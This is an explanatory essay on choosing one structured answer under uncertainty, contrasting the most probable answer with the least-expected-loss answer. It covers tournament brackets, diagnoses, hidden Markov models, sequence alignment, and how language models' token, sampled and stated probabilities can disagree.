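# Choosing one structured answer from uncertain beliefs

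## Probabilities for the whole and probabilities for the parts

A structured answer has several linked parts, such as a tournament bracket, a ranking of job candidates, a set of diagnoses or a graph of which genes regulate which. People often have to give such an answer when they have only probabilities. A forecaster may give one team a 60% chance of winning its game and another team a 55% chance of winning a different game, but must enter one winner per game. This is a forced choice, which requires one definite option and allows neither abstention nor probabilities in its place. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, addresses how best to respond. The question has also become a practical one for large language models, because users ask them for complete, definite answers and the models generate those answers from probability distributions.

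Probabilities attach both to complete answers and to their parts, and the two can favour different choices. Four teams are enough to show it.

### A four-team tournament

The example comes from an essay on college basketball pools, first posted in March 2016 on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Team A plays B in one semi-final, C plays D in the other, and the winners meet in the final. A always beats B and would always beat D. C beats D with probability 0.6. A and C are evenly matched.

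An outcome is a complete account of what happens, here the winner of each of the three games. Since B never wins and D never beats A, only three outcomes are possible. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its game results.

| Outcome | Winner of A v B | Winner of C v D | Champion | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C in the final | A | C | A | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
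| C beats A in the final | A | C | C | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A beats D in the final | A | D | A | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete outcome. The mode, or most probable complete outcome, is the bottom row, in which D upsets C.

A marginal probability is the probability of one part of the outcome, whatever happens to the other parts. It is the sum of the probabilities of the rows in which that part occurs. C wins its semi-final in the first two rows, so the marginal probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and D's is 0.4. A takes the title in the first and third rows, with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and C takes it with probability 0.3. A is certain to reach the final.

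Recovering the joint distribution from the marginals is harder. In the table, the probability that C wins its semi-final and A wins the title is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.42 obtained by multiplying the marginals, 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying would be correct if the two events were independent, but A's chance of the title falls from certainty to one half when C reaches the final.

The rules also constrain which parts of a bracket can go together. Someone filling in the three blanks separately could write A or B in the first, C or D in the second and any of the four teams as champion, which makes 16 combinations. In half of them, the champion has already lost a semi-final. The other eight are consistent, meaning that all their parts can be true together under the rules of the task. Consistency doesn't depend on likelihood. For example, a bracket in which B wins both its semi-final and the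 title is consistent, but its probability is zero.

A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is for a given outcome. Suppose the forecaster predicts that A will beat D in the final, but C beats A in the final. The bracket has two of the three winners wrong. Its loss is 2 in a pool that counts wrong games, but 1 in a pool that gives every imperfect bracket a loss of 1 and a perfect bracket a loss of 0. A score is a loss with the sign reversed, so the many pools that give more points for later rounds are using a third loss.

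All of this applies whether or not the probabilities are any good. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. Calibration can be tested over a long run of forecasts but not on a single tournament. The essay on The Conversation gives an example from the American college tournament, whose organisers rank ("seed") the entrants. Fifth seeds have beaten twelfth seeds 65% of the time. If that pattern holds, a forecaster who gives every fifth seed a 65% chance in those games will be roughly calibrated on them without any idea of which ones will be upsets. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *CALIBER*, a study of how language models report confidence, that a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, while giving no hint of which answers are wrong.

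### Three ways to read a language model's probabilities

For a basketball game, the probabilities might come from past results, betting odds or team ratings. For a language model, there are three sources: the probabilities it computes while generating text, how often it gives each answer when asked the same question many times, and the probabilities it writes when asked for them.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a language model's probabilities for possible answers. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how evenly sampling draws. At temperature 1 the draw follows the computed probabilities, lower values shift it toward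 the most probable tokens, and 0 makes it greedy. Suppose the question is who wins the semi-final between C and D, the reply must be a single letter, and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.54 and "D" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing each by their sum of 0.90 gives 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, apply this calculation at the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. They label the result "model belief" but take no position on whether models have beliefs.

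For longer replies the calculation gets awkward, because one answer can take many forms. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out, and the probability of any one wording understates the probability of the answer. The remedy is to add the wordings up. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, define a function g that turns each text s into the structured answer it expresses. The probability of a structured answer ℓ given a prompt x is then the total probability of all the texts that express it:

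p(ℓ | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every text s with g(s) = ℓ.

Nobody can list all possible texts, so in practice one estimates the sum by sampling. This means asking the model the same question many times in separate conversations, reducing each reply to its three winners, and counting the results. The share of replies with A beating D in the final estimates the joint probability of that bracket, and the share with A as champion estimates a marginal probability. Sampling also works when there are too many brackets to list in a table. A 64-team tournament has 63 games and 2^63 possible brackets, about nine quintillion, but a thousand sampled brackets still give usable estimates for individual games.

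A stated probability is one that the model writes out when asked. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast with 80% for sun, 15% for cloud and 5% for rain. Stated probabilities are the easiest kind to obtain and sometimes the only alternative to sampling, since providers do not always release token probabilities. For instance, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts has listed token probabilities as unsupported. But the model generates stated probabilities as text, and ordinary generation does not guarantee that they will add up to 1, or that the 70% a model writes for A winning the title will match how often it names A as champion.

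### Why the readings disagree

Sun and Zhang proved that an option's token probability, averaged over many runs, equals its long-run frequency among the answers if the model samples at temperature 1 from its full vocabulary. Other settings break this equality. At temperature 0.5, for example, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31 in the samples.

The averaging matters most for models that reason in writing before they answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to C in 60% of runs, after which the model gives the token "C" a probability of 0.99, and to D in the other 40%, after which "C" gets 0.01. Each run looks nearly certain, but the average probability of "C" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6, which is also how often C appears as the answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) avoids reading token probabilities after a reasoning trace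 in its experiments because the trace may already have committed the model to an answer. Stated probabilities shift in the same way, and the values before and after reasoning can differ and both be correct because they estimate different things. Finlay and colleagues distinguish confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates the model's chance of solving the problem at all, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that the answer it reached is right.

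Even without any reasoning, a token's probability depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect in five open models on four question-answering datasets, holding each model's answer fixed and reading its probability after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. The ordering of the answers changed too. Token scores were worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but better on average after the original prompt. Earlier studies disagreed about which of the two measures is more trustworthy, and reading the token score after different prompts could explain some of that disagreement.

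The widest gaps are between the probabilities models state and the answers they sample. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options A and B at random, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the two numbers changed its answer from A to B, so the instruction did affect its answer. Raising the temperature could not fix the sampling on some of their tasks, because the leading token was so much more probable than the others that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

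*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the same kind of error in the token probabilities of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, the model assigned heads a probability of 0.678. The results are also evidence against assuming that stated probabilities are generally reliable. The model nearly always named the right type of distribution and its parameters, but when it had to write out a probability for each outcome, the numbers were as far off as its draws.

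Part of the cause seems to be post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. Jang and colleagues followed one family of models, OLMo 2, through post-training and found that the samples moved further from the requested distribution at each stage. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on ordinary factual questions, rather than obedience to a stated distribution. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. This confidence was well calibrated for base models that answered directly, but instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning each broke the calibration.

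The coin experiments should be interpreted with care, though, because they require a random draw, while a forecasting question is about who will win. A model that returns the same side of the coin every time has failed to draw randomly. But a person who thinks C has a 60% chance against D, and who must name one team, can sensibly name C every time. If a model does the same, its samples will show C at 100%, which reflects how it answers more than its uncertainty about the game. Separate tests are needed to measure how closely models' forced choices follow their probabilities.

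### What a single answer hides

One answer carries much less information than any of these readings. Sun and Zhang illustrate the loss with a model that chooses greedily between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, before and after Pampers cuts its price. The answer flips if the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but not if it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, a change 24 times as large. A single sampled answer is no more informative, because "A beats D in the final" might come from a model that gives that bracket a probability of 0.4, as in the table, or 0.95.

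Greedy decoding of a structured answer can also give different results depending on the order in which the parts are written, even when the underlying probabilities are the same. Suppose a model's token probabilities match the tournament table exactly and it fills in the bracket in the order of play. For the second semi-final it writes C, at 0.6 against 0.4. The final is then an even match between A and C, so the finished bracket has probability 0.3 whichever it picks, and it cannot reach the mode, which has probability 0.4. If the same model names the champion first, it writes A, at 0.7. Given that A is champion, the other finalist is D with probability 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, so it writes D and reaches the mode. A greedy bracket therefore doesn't reliably show which complete outcome is most probable under the model.

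A forecaster who has the whole table avoids these difficulties but still has to choose which of two brackets to hand in. The most probable bracket sends D to the final, even though D is more likely than not to lose its semi-final. Picking the more likely winner of every game gives a bracket in which C wins the semi-final and A becomes champion, but that bracket has only a 0.3 chance of being entirely right.

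## The most probable answer and the answer with the least expected loss

Which of these two brackets is better depends on how the pool counts errors. In decision theory, a forecaster who knows the loss should give the answer with the lowest average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Let p(y) be the probability of outcome y, and L(a, y) the loss of answer a when y turns out true. The expected loss of a is

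R(a) = Σ p(y) L(a, y), summed over every outcome y.

The least-loss answer, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is the permitted answer with the smallest R(a). If several answers tie, any of them can be chosen. In a pool that awards points instead of penalties, the same answer has the highest expected score. Tomov and colleagues apply this definition to language models, taking p from the model's distribution over structured answers.

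### Exact-match loss and the mode

Exact-match loss is 0 if the whole answer is right and 1 otherwise. In the sum for R(a), the outcome identical to a contributes nothing and every other outcome contributes its full probability. All the probabilities together add up to 1, so

R(a) = 1 − p(a).

The expected loss is smallest when p(a) is largest, so the answer with the least expected loss is the mode. How close that answer is to the other outcomes makes no difference.

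### Hamming loss and the separate parts

Hamming loss is the number of wrong parts, and its expected value is easy to calculate because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the items depend on one another. Call the parts of the answer a_1 to a_n. Part i is wrong with probability 1 − p_i(a_i), where p_i(a_i) is the marginal probability that this part of the outcome takes the value a_i. Adding up the parts gives

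R(a) = Σ (1 − p_i(a_i)), summed over every part i.

Each term depends on only one part of the answer. If the parts can take any combination of values, the forecaster can minimize each term separately, and therefore the total, by choosing the most probable value of each part. For a set or a graph, each part is a yes-or-no question about whether to include one possible member or connection. The answer with the least expected loss includes those with a probability above one half and leaves out those below it.

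### The tournament solved

The table shows how many of the three games each bracket gets right under each outcome.

| Bracket handed in | If A beats C (0.3) | If C beats A (0.3) | If A beats D (0.4) | Chance of being all right | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats D in the final (the mode) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| A beats C in the final (the favourites) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
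| C beats A in the final | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The other five consistent brackets all do worse, because each contains a result that the forecaster thinks impossible. The forecaster should submit the mode, which includes an upset, under exact-match loss, and the bracket of favourites under Hamming loss. The expected number of correct results in the bracket of favourites, 2.3, is also the sum of three marginal probabilities: 1 for A in the first semi-final, 0.6 for C in the second and 0.7 for A as champion.

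The two brackets differ only in the game between C and D, where picking the underdog gets 0.2 fewer games right on average. The most probable bracket includes the upset because a win for C leads to an even final, which splits C's probability of 0.6 into two outcomes of 0.3 each, while a win for D leads to a single outcome with probability 0.4.

### Why additive losses need only the marginal probabilities

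An additive loss gives each part i a weight w_i, such as the extra points many pools award for naming the champion. Each term in the Hamming formula is then multiplied by its weight:

R(a) = Σ w_i (1 − p_i(a_i)), summed over every part i.

The derivation still holds if the rules exclude some combinations of parts. The forecaster then compares R(a) across the consistent answers only, and the formula for each still contains only weights and marginal probabilities. The marginals and the rules are therefore enough to find the best consistent answer, though this may take a search, since the most probable values of the parts may not be consistent with each other. In the four-team tournament they are consistent, so the bracket of favourites is best whatever the weights. With four points for the champion and one for each semi-final, for instance, its expected score is 4.4 points, compared with 4.2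 for the mode.

*A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) defines a decomposable loss as a sum of separate losses for the parts. The definition allows different penalties for the two possible mistakes about a part. If missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should list any disease whose probability p satisfies 3p > 1 − p, or p > 25%. Losses that are not decomposable require probabilities for combinations of parts. At the extreme, exact-match loss can require the whole joint distribution.

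Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 60% chance of having disease X and a 60% chance of having disease Y. The first thinks the diseases are independent, so "both" has probability 0.36, each disease alone 0.24 and neither 0.16. The second thinks the diseases seldom occur together, and gives 0.2 to both, 0.4 to X alone and 0.4 to Y alone. Under exact-match loss, the first doctor should list both diseases and the second should list only one. Under Hamming loss, each doctor should list both diseases, and the expected number of correct diagnoses is 1.2 out of 2.

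### When the two answers coincide

If the parts are independent and can combine freely, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. This product is largest when every factor is largest, so the mode consists of the most probable value of each part, as in the first doctor's answer.

The two answers also coincide whenever the mode has a probability above one half. The marginal probability of each value in the mode adds up every outcome containing that value, including the mode itself, so it also exceeds one half. Each value is therefore the most probable one for its part, and the two answers coincide under any consistency rules and any weights. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues prove both results for yes-or-no labels in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification*. The tournament meets neither condition, since its games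 are linked and its mode has a probability of only 0.4.

A mode with a tiny probability can still be a good answer. Take a checklist of 100 independent items, each with a 90% chance of passing. The mode is that all 100 pass, and its probability is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But a forecaster who predicts 100 passes will get 90 items right on average, and at least 85 right 96% of the time. No other answer has lower expected exact-match or Hamming loss. Every complete answer to a checklist this long has a low probability, so the mode's low probability alone is not evidence against it.

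### How much the wrong choice can cost

Multi-label classification means choosing all the labels that apply to an item, such as the topics of a news article. Around 2010, many researchers believed that the best results required modeling how the labels depend on one another. In *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*, Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2010) argued that this dependence matters when predictions are scored by exact match, but that the marginals are enough for Hamming loss. One of their examples uses two labels with the same joint probabilities as the tournament.

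The regret analysis by Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues measures how much worse a forecaster does by minimising the wrong loss. The answer with the least Hamming loss can have almost 50 percentage points less chance of being entirely right than the mode. For example, suppose the second doctor's probabilities were instead 0.49 for X alone, 0.49 for Y alone and 0.02 for both. Each disease would then have a marginal probability of 0.51, so a doctor minimising Hamming loss would list both. That list would be entirely right 2% of the time, against 49% for either disease alone, and would raise the average number of correct judgements only from 1.00 to 1.02.

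The opposite mistake can be just as serious. For m labels, where m is greater than 3, the mode's expected share of wrong labels can exceed the minimum by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2), which is two thirds for ten labels. The construction behind this result puts the mode far from every other possible outcome. For example, the outcome in which all ten labels apply could have a probability just over 1/12, while the outcome in which none apply and the ten outcomes in which exactly one applies each have a probability just under 1/12. The mode lists all ten labels and gets about 8.3 wrong on average, while an empty list gets about 1.7 wrong.

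These are worst cases, constructed to show how large the gap can get, and the gap may be far smaller on real data. They still show that a method can be excellent under one loss and poor under the other. Dembczyński and colleagues criticise a habit of presenting new methods as good across many losses without saying which one they are meant to minimise.

### Decoding hidden states

The same choice had come up decades earlier in work on hidden Markov models. These models describe a sequence of states, each depending on the one before, that researchers observe only through noisy data. Engineers use them to recover transmitted messages, and biologists to find genes in DNA. The Viterbi path is the mode, the most probable complete sequence of states. Posterior decoding picks the most probable state at each position separately, which maximises the expected number of correct states.

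*Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models* (Bæk, Coll Macià and colleagues, 2025) compares the Viterbi path with posterior decoding on yearly counts of major earthquakes from 1900 to 2006. The model has a quiet state averaging 15.4 earthquakes a year and an active state averaging 26.0. The two methods give different states for only two years, 1918 and 1973. In general, though, the Viterbi path tends to change state too rarely, and posterior decoding often changes state in ways that are unlikely or even impossible under the model.

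Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, trace the belief that the difference between the two methods is negligible partly to a judgment in a 1974 paper on error-correcting codes that they would perform almost identically in most applications. They note that models in telecommunications usually had only two states, which leaves little room for the methods to differ. In one of their examples with real data and six hidden states, the accuracy of the two methods differed by more than 13%.

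### Centroids in biology

The problem was acute for biologists because their structured answers are so large. Aligning two DNA sequences, for example, means deciding which positions in one correspond to which positions in the other. Two sequences of 20 letters each have more than 10^29 possible local alignments. Standard methods return the single best-scoring alignment, which is the most probable one under a suitable probability model.

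In 2008, Carvalho and Lawrence proposed an alternative, the centroid estimator, which chooses the answer with the least expected Hamming loss. *Bayesian Centroid Estimation for Motif Discovery* compares it to a median rather than a mode because it accounts for where most of the probability lies. Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues (2011) extended it in *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* by adding an adjustable weight on finding true pairs, like the doctor's extra weight on missed diseases. They warn that parts chosen separately do not always form a permitted answer. Alignments avoid this problem because two pairs that exclude each other cannot both have a probability above one half.

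*Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment* (Webb-Robertson, McCue and Lawrence, 2008) tested centroids on 20 genes that humans share with rodents and on the stretch of DNA just before each gene. The most probable alignments had probabilities between 10^−37 and 10^−249. As with the checklist, a low probability does not by itself make an alignment bad, so the researchers also drew 1,000 alignments from the model and measured how far from the centroid, and from the most probable alignment, one had to go to include 95% of them. For the stretches before the genes, this distance was smaller for the centroid in 19 of the 20 cases. In 11 cases the difference was more than 600 base pairs. For the genes themselves, which evolution has changed little, the two alignments were about equally good.

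The centroid has the smallest average distance from the model's alignments by definition, so it would be surprising if its 95% distance were often larger. The result also shows only how well an alignment represents the model's probabilities, which could be wrong. Better evidence comes from a 1995 study by Miyazawa, which Webb-Robertson and colleagues describe. Miyazawa used alignments of the same kind as centroids to predict protein structures, and the predictions were fairly consistently closer to the structures found by X-ray crystallography than predictions from the highest-scoring alignments.

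### The argument for the least-loss answer

These results show which answer minimises which loss. The claim that a forecaster ought to give the least-loss answer needs an argument, which follows.

1. The forecaster must give one answer from a list of permitted answers.
2. The probabilities p(y) express everything the forecaster believes about which outcome is true.
3. The loss L(a, y) expresses everything that matters about giving answer a when y is true.
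4. Of two answers, the one with the lower expected loss is the better choice.
5. Therefore the forecaster should give a permitted answer with the smallest expected loss.

The probabilities are often wrong, but that is no reason to prefer the mode, which comes from the same probabilities. Under an additive loss, the least-loss answer is safer than the mode against one kind of error. Suppose a doctor is wrong about how often X and Y occur together but right about how common each one is. The doctor will still find the best list under Hamming loss, but the error could change the mode.

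The loss can also be wrong. *How Much Math Do You Need to Win Your March Madness Pool?*, the Scientific American version of the essay that supplied the four-team tournament, points out that a high expected score is only a means to beating the other entrants. In 2015, 48% of the players in ESPN's online pool picked Kentucky as champion, so anyone who also picked Kentucky would have had to beat many people on the remaining games. The argument still applies to an entrant who cares only about winning, but with a different loss, which depends on what the others pick.

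The fourth premise, that the average is the right thing to minimise, is the most open to dispute. Over a long series of separate questions, a forecaster's average loss will come close to the average of the expected losses, so it makes sense to minimise each one. But a single tournament has no long run, so a forecaster may care about risk as well as the average. The bracket of favourites is certain to get two or three games right, while the mode has a 40% chance of getting three right and a 30% chance of getting only one.

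Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, handles this by including the attitude to risk in the loss. Let one correct game be worth 0, three correct games be worth 1, and two be worth t, a number between 0 and 1. The bracket of favourites is then worth 0.3 + 0.7t on average and the mode is worth 0.4 + 0.3t, so the favourites are better if t is above 1/4. Hamming loss corresponds to t = 1/2 and exact-match loss to t = 0, so a forecaster can give a perfect bracket more weight than Hamming loss does and still do better with the favourites. Someone who still rejects averaging after this adjustment rejects expected utility theory itself, which the argument assumes.

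### Does the mode say what the forecaster thinks happened?

A defender of the mode could reply that this treats an answer as a bet, when the question was about what happened. On this view the mode is the only honest report, because it describes the outcome the forecaster considers most likely, while the least-loss answer may describe something the forecaster hardly believes. For example, the doctor lists both diseases but gives "both diseases" a probability of only 0.02, so anyone who reads the list as a description of the patient will be badly misled.

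But the most probable outcome can still be improbable. The most probable bracket for the four-team tournament has a 60% chance of containing an error, and it includes a win for D that the forecaster doesn't expect. The forecaster believes each pick in the bracket of favourites on its own, but the picks are unlikely to all be right. "What the forecaster thinks happened" could refer to either bracket.

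In other cases the mode is plainly the worse description. In the ten-label example, the forecaster is almost 92% sure that at most one label applies, but the mode lists all ten. Similarly, Lember and Koloydenko point out that in hidden Markov models, many similar paths may together be more probable than the single most probable path, which need not resemble any of them.

Sometimes no single answer is a good description. On the 100-item checklist, the forecaster is nearly certain that something will fail, but both the mode and the Hamming answer predict no failures. Bæk and colleagues found the same problem in data on a fetal lamb's movements. The Viterbi path and posterior decoding gave the same answer, which had two bursts of activity, but the probability of exactly two bursts was only about 50%. Someone who wants to know how many bursts there were should look at the probability of each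 possible number.

The mode also depends on how much detail the outcomes include. Suppose the pool adds a question about whether the final will be won by more than 20 points. A and C are evenly matched, so assume that a final between them never ends that way, while A beats D by more than 20 points half the time. The outcome with probability 0.4 splits into two of 0.2, and the most probable outcomes are now the two in which C reaches the final, at 0.3 each. The mode's pick for the semi-final has changed from D to C, although the marginal probabilities for the three original games are the same as before. The picks that minimise Hamming loss on those games depend only on these marginals, so they don't change.

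Gene finding has the same problem. Lember and Koloydenko explain that many paths through a model's hidden states can correspond to the same division of a DNA sequence into coding and non-coding regions. The division taken from the most probable path is generally worse than the most probable division.

The defender can answer that the question determines the level of detail, so if a pool entry names only three winners, margins of victory are irrelevant. That seems right, but setting the level of detail means deciding which differences between outcomes count as errors, and that is a choice of loss. An additive loss also requires deciding what counts as a part and how much weight each part gets. The mode is the correct reply to someone who asks for the single most likely set of three winners, because they have already made that choice, but someone who wants as many winners as possible should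 get the favourites.

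## Brackets, where the picks must fit together

Picking the most probable winner of each game can produce an impossible bracket, though it happened not to in the tournament between A, B, C and D.

Suppose X plays Y in one semi-final and Y wins with probability 0.55. Z is certain to win the other. In the final, X would beat Z with probability 0.9, while Y and Z are evenly matched. X therefore wins the title with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, Y with probability 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and Z with probability 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.32. Y is the favourite in the semi-final and X is the favourite for the title, but X can't win the title without beating Y.

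This pair of picks breaks a rule stated in *Metric Dimensions of March Madness Brackets* (Spiro, 2026). A team picked to win any game after its first must also be picked to win its previous game. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) writes the same rule as an inequality. Let x(t, r) be 1 if the bracket has team t winning in round r, and 0 otherwise. Then x(t, r) ≤ x(t, r−1) for every round after the first. Each game must also have exactly one winner.

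In a large tournament, the rule excludes nearly all combinations of picks. An entrant could fill in 63 blanks in 2^120 ways by choosing any team that could win each game, ignoring the other blanks. Only 2^63 of these are consistent, or about one in 144 quadrillion.

### Which favourite to give up

An entrant who believes these probabilities has to give up either Y as the semi-final pick or X as the final pick. The table compares the four consistent pairs of picks that have any chance of being right. It leaves out the point for Z's semi-final, which is certain.

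| Semi-final | Title | Chance both are right | Expected points if the final is worth 1 | Expected points if the final is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Z | 0.275 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| X | X | 0.405 | 0.855 | 1.26 |
| Y | Y | 0.275 | 0.825 | 1.10 |
| X | Z | 0.045 | 0.77 | 1.09 |

With one point per game, the best entry has Y winning the semi-final and then losing to Z. The forecaster thinks a final between Y and Z would be even, but Z is a better pick for the title than Y because Z can still win it if Y loses to X. With two points for the final, the best entry has X winning both games, which is also the mode.

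The impossible entry, Y for the semi-final and X for the title, would average 0.955 points under the first rule if a pool accepted it. That is more than any consistent entry would average, although the two picks could never both score. The figure is a useful upper bound, because no consistent bracket can average more than the sum of the separate favourites' probabilities.

### The effect of round weights

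Choosing X loses 0.10 points in the semi-final and gains 0.085 for every point that the final is worth, so X is the better choice once the final is worth more than about 1.18 times as much as the semi-final. Spiro names two common scoring systems, which award a multiple of either i or 2^i points for each correct pick in round i. In a four-team tournament, both make the final worth twice as much as a semi-final, so X is the better choice under either system.

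In a 64-team tournament the two systems differ much more. In the version of doubling that Decary and colleagues call standard, a correct pick earns 1 point in the first round and 32 in the final. Each of the six rounds is worth 32 points in total, so a perfect bracket scores 192. Someone who picks the right champion has also picked that team's five earlier wins, and those six games earn 63 points, almost a third of the maximum. If every game counted equally, they would earn less than a tenth of the maximum.

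When later rounds are worth more points, the choice of champion depends more on each team's chance of winning the title and less on its chances in earlier rounds. It can also be worth picking against more early-round favourites so that the chosen champion can advance.

### Finding the best bracket without listing them all

Comparing every bracket is easy with four teams but impossible with 64. *March Madness and the Office Pool* (Kaplan and Garstka, 2001) presents a method that finds the exact answer in a second or two on the computers of the time. The method starts from the probability p(i, j) that team i would beat team j, for every pair of teams.

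The first step is to work out which teams can reach each game. The teams are numbered from 1 to 64 in the order of the draw. After the first round, each game is between the winners of two neighbouring games, so the winners of games 1 and 2 meet in game 1 of the next round, the winners of games 3 and 4 meet in game 2, and so on. The teams that could play in a game are therefore all those that could play in either of the two games that lead to it. For example, the second game of round 3 must be between two of the teams numbered 9 to 16. This structure also means that any two teams can meet in only one particular game.

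Next comes each team's chance of winning each game. Let q_r(i) be the marginal probability that team i wins its game in round r, with q_0(i) = 1 for every team before play starts. To win in round r, a team has to win in round r − 1 and then beat whichever opponent has come through:

q_r(i) = q_{r−1}(i) × Σ q_{r−1}(j) p(i, j), summed over every opponent j that i could meet in round r.

The title chances of X, Y and Z above come from this formula. *Using Conformal Win Probability to Predict the Winners of the Cancelled 2020 NCAA Basketball Tournaments* (2022) credits a general version to Edwards (1991) and notes that simulating the tournament many times only estimates the same numbers and takes much more computing.

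Choosing the picks is the last part, and it uses dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let F_r(i) be the highest expected score available from i's game in round r and all the games leading to it, provided that the bracket has i winning that game. Let w_r be the points for a correct pick in round r. Then, starting from F_0(i) = 0,

F_r(i) = F_{r−1}(i) + max F_{r−1}(j) + w_r q_r(i), where the maximum is over the same opponents j.

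The first term covers the section of the draw that i came from, where i must be the predicted winner. The second covers the section that i's opponent came from, where the entrant can make whatever picks score best. The third is the expected score from the game itself. The two sections can be treated separately because consistency links them only through the winner of the game between them, and an additive score depends only on marginal probabilities.

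For X, Y and Z, with two points for the final, the semi-final values are 0.45 for X, 0.55 for Y and 1 for Z. X as champion is worth 0.45 + 1 + 2 × 0.405 = 2.26. Z as champion is worth 1 + 0.55 + 2 × 0.32 = 2.19, including 0.55 for Y, the better pick in the semi-final that Z doesn't play in. Y as champion is worth 2.10. Each total is the one in the table plus the certain point for Z's semi-final.

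To recover the whole bracket, the program takes the champion with the highest value and enters it as the winner of all its games. The predicted loser of each game is the team with the highest value in the opposing section, so the program enters that team as the winner of its own earlier games, and repeats this back to the first round. This guarantees that the picks are consistent. For 64 teams and six rounds, the program stores only 384 values of F. The essay on The Conversation describes the procedure as building the best bracket for each of the 64 possible champions and then choosing among them.

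Breiter and Carlin had used brute force on the problem in 1997. Kaplan and Garstka report that the pair scored all 32,768 brackets for a 16-team regional tournament against 10,000 simulations each, which took eight hours, and that they didn't attempt the full draw.

The points can also depend on which team the entrant picks, as in pools that award extra points for upsets. The program then uses that team's own points in place of w_r. Kaplan and Garstka note that finding the best bracket is easier than calculating the variance of any single bracket's score, which depends on how the games are related.

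### Tests on the 1998 and 1999 tournaments

Kaplan and Garstka tried the method on the main college tournament and the smaller National Invitational Tournament in both years, a total of 188 games. They took the head-to-head probabilities from three sources: regular-season results, Jeff Sagarin's ratings, and Las Vegas betting lines. They compared the method with simply picking the better seed.

They also calculated what their brackets would have scored in a real pool that Erik Packard, a mathematics professor, ran on the main tournament. The pool awarded more points for correct picks in later rounds, and a correct pick of a team seeded n earned (1 + n)/2 times as much as a correct pick of a top seed.

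| Basis for the picks | Correct winners, out of 188 | Packard pool, 1998 | Packard pool, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 106 | 233,702 | 239,256 |
| Regular season | 111 | 356,969 | 274,956 |
| Sagarin ratings | 108 | 274,572 | 405,421 |
| Las Vegas odds | 110 | 213,285 | 299,942 |
| Actual winner of the pool | – | 218,545 | 333,572 |

When every game counted equally, the three models got about 58% of the winners right, while random picks would get about a third. But picking by seed got 56%, and a difference of two to five games out of 188 is too small to show that the models were better. The models' brackets also agreed with the seed-based bracket on 78% to 83% of the games, which left little room for a difference to appear.

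A bracket has to name the winners of later rounds before anyone knows who will play in them, which helps explain why such an elaborate method reached an accuracy of only 58%. When Decary and colleagues checked the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's ratings on tournaments from 2017 to 2023, the favourite won 71% of the games. That figure counts only matchups that took place, whereas a bracket's pick for a later round may be eliminated before reaching it.

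Under Packard's rule, five of the six optimised brackets beat the seeds, and three would have won the pool. The rule makes some upsets worth predicting even when they are unlikely. A correct first-round pick earned 5,670 points for a fifth seed and 12,285 for a twelfth seed. If the fifth seed wins 65% of the time, picking it earns about 3,690 points on average and picking the twelfth seed earns about 4,300, ignoring later rounds.

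The comparison favours the models, though, because someone who simply follows the seeds ignores the scoring rule. A fairer test would also convert the seeds into probabilities and run them through the same program. Two tournaments are also very few when the standard deviation of a single bracket's score was between 47,000 and 139,000 points. Following the seeds would have won the 1998 pool. Still, Kaplan and Garstka conclude that optimising matters more when the scoring rule is further from a simple count of winners, and the tests make that plausible.

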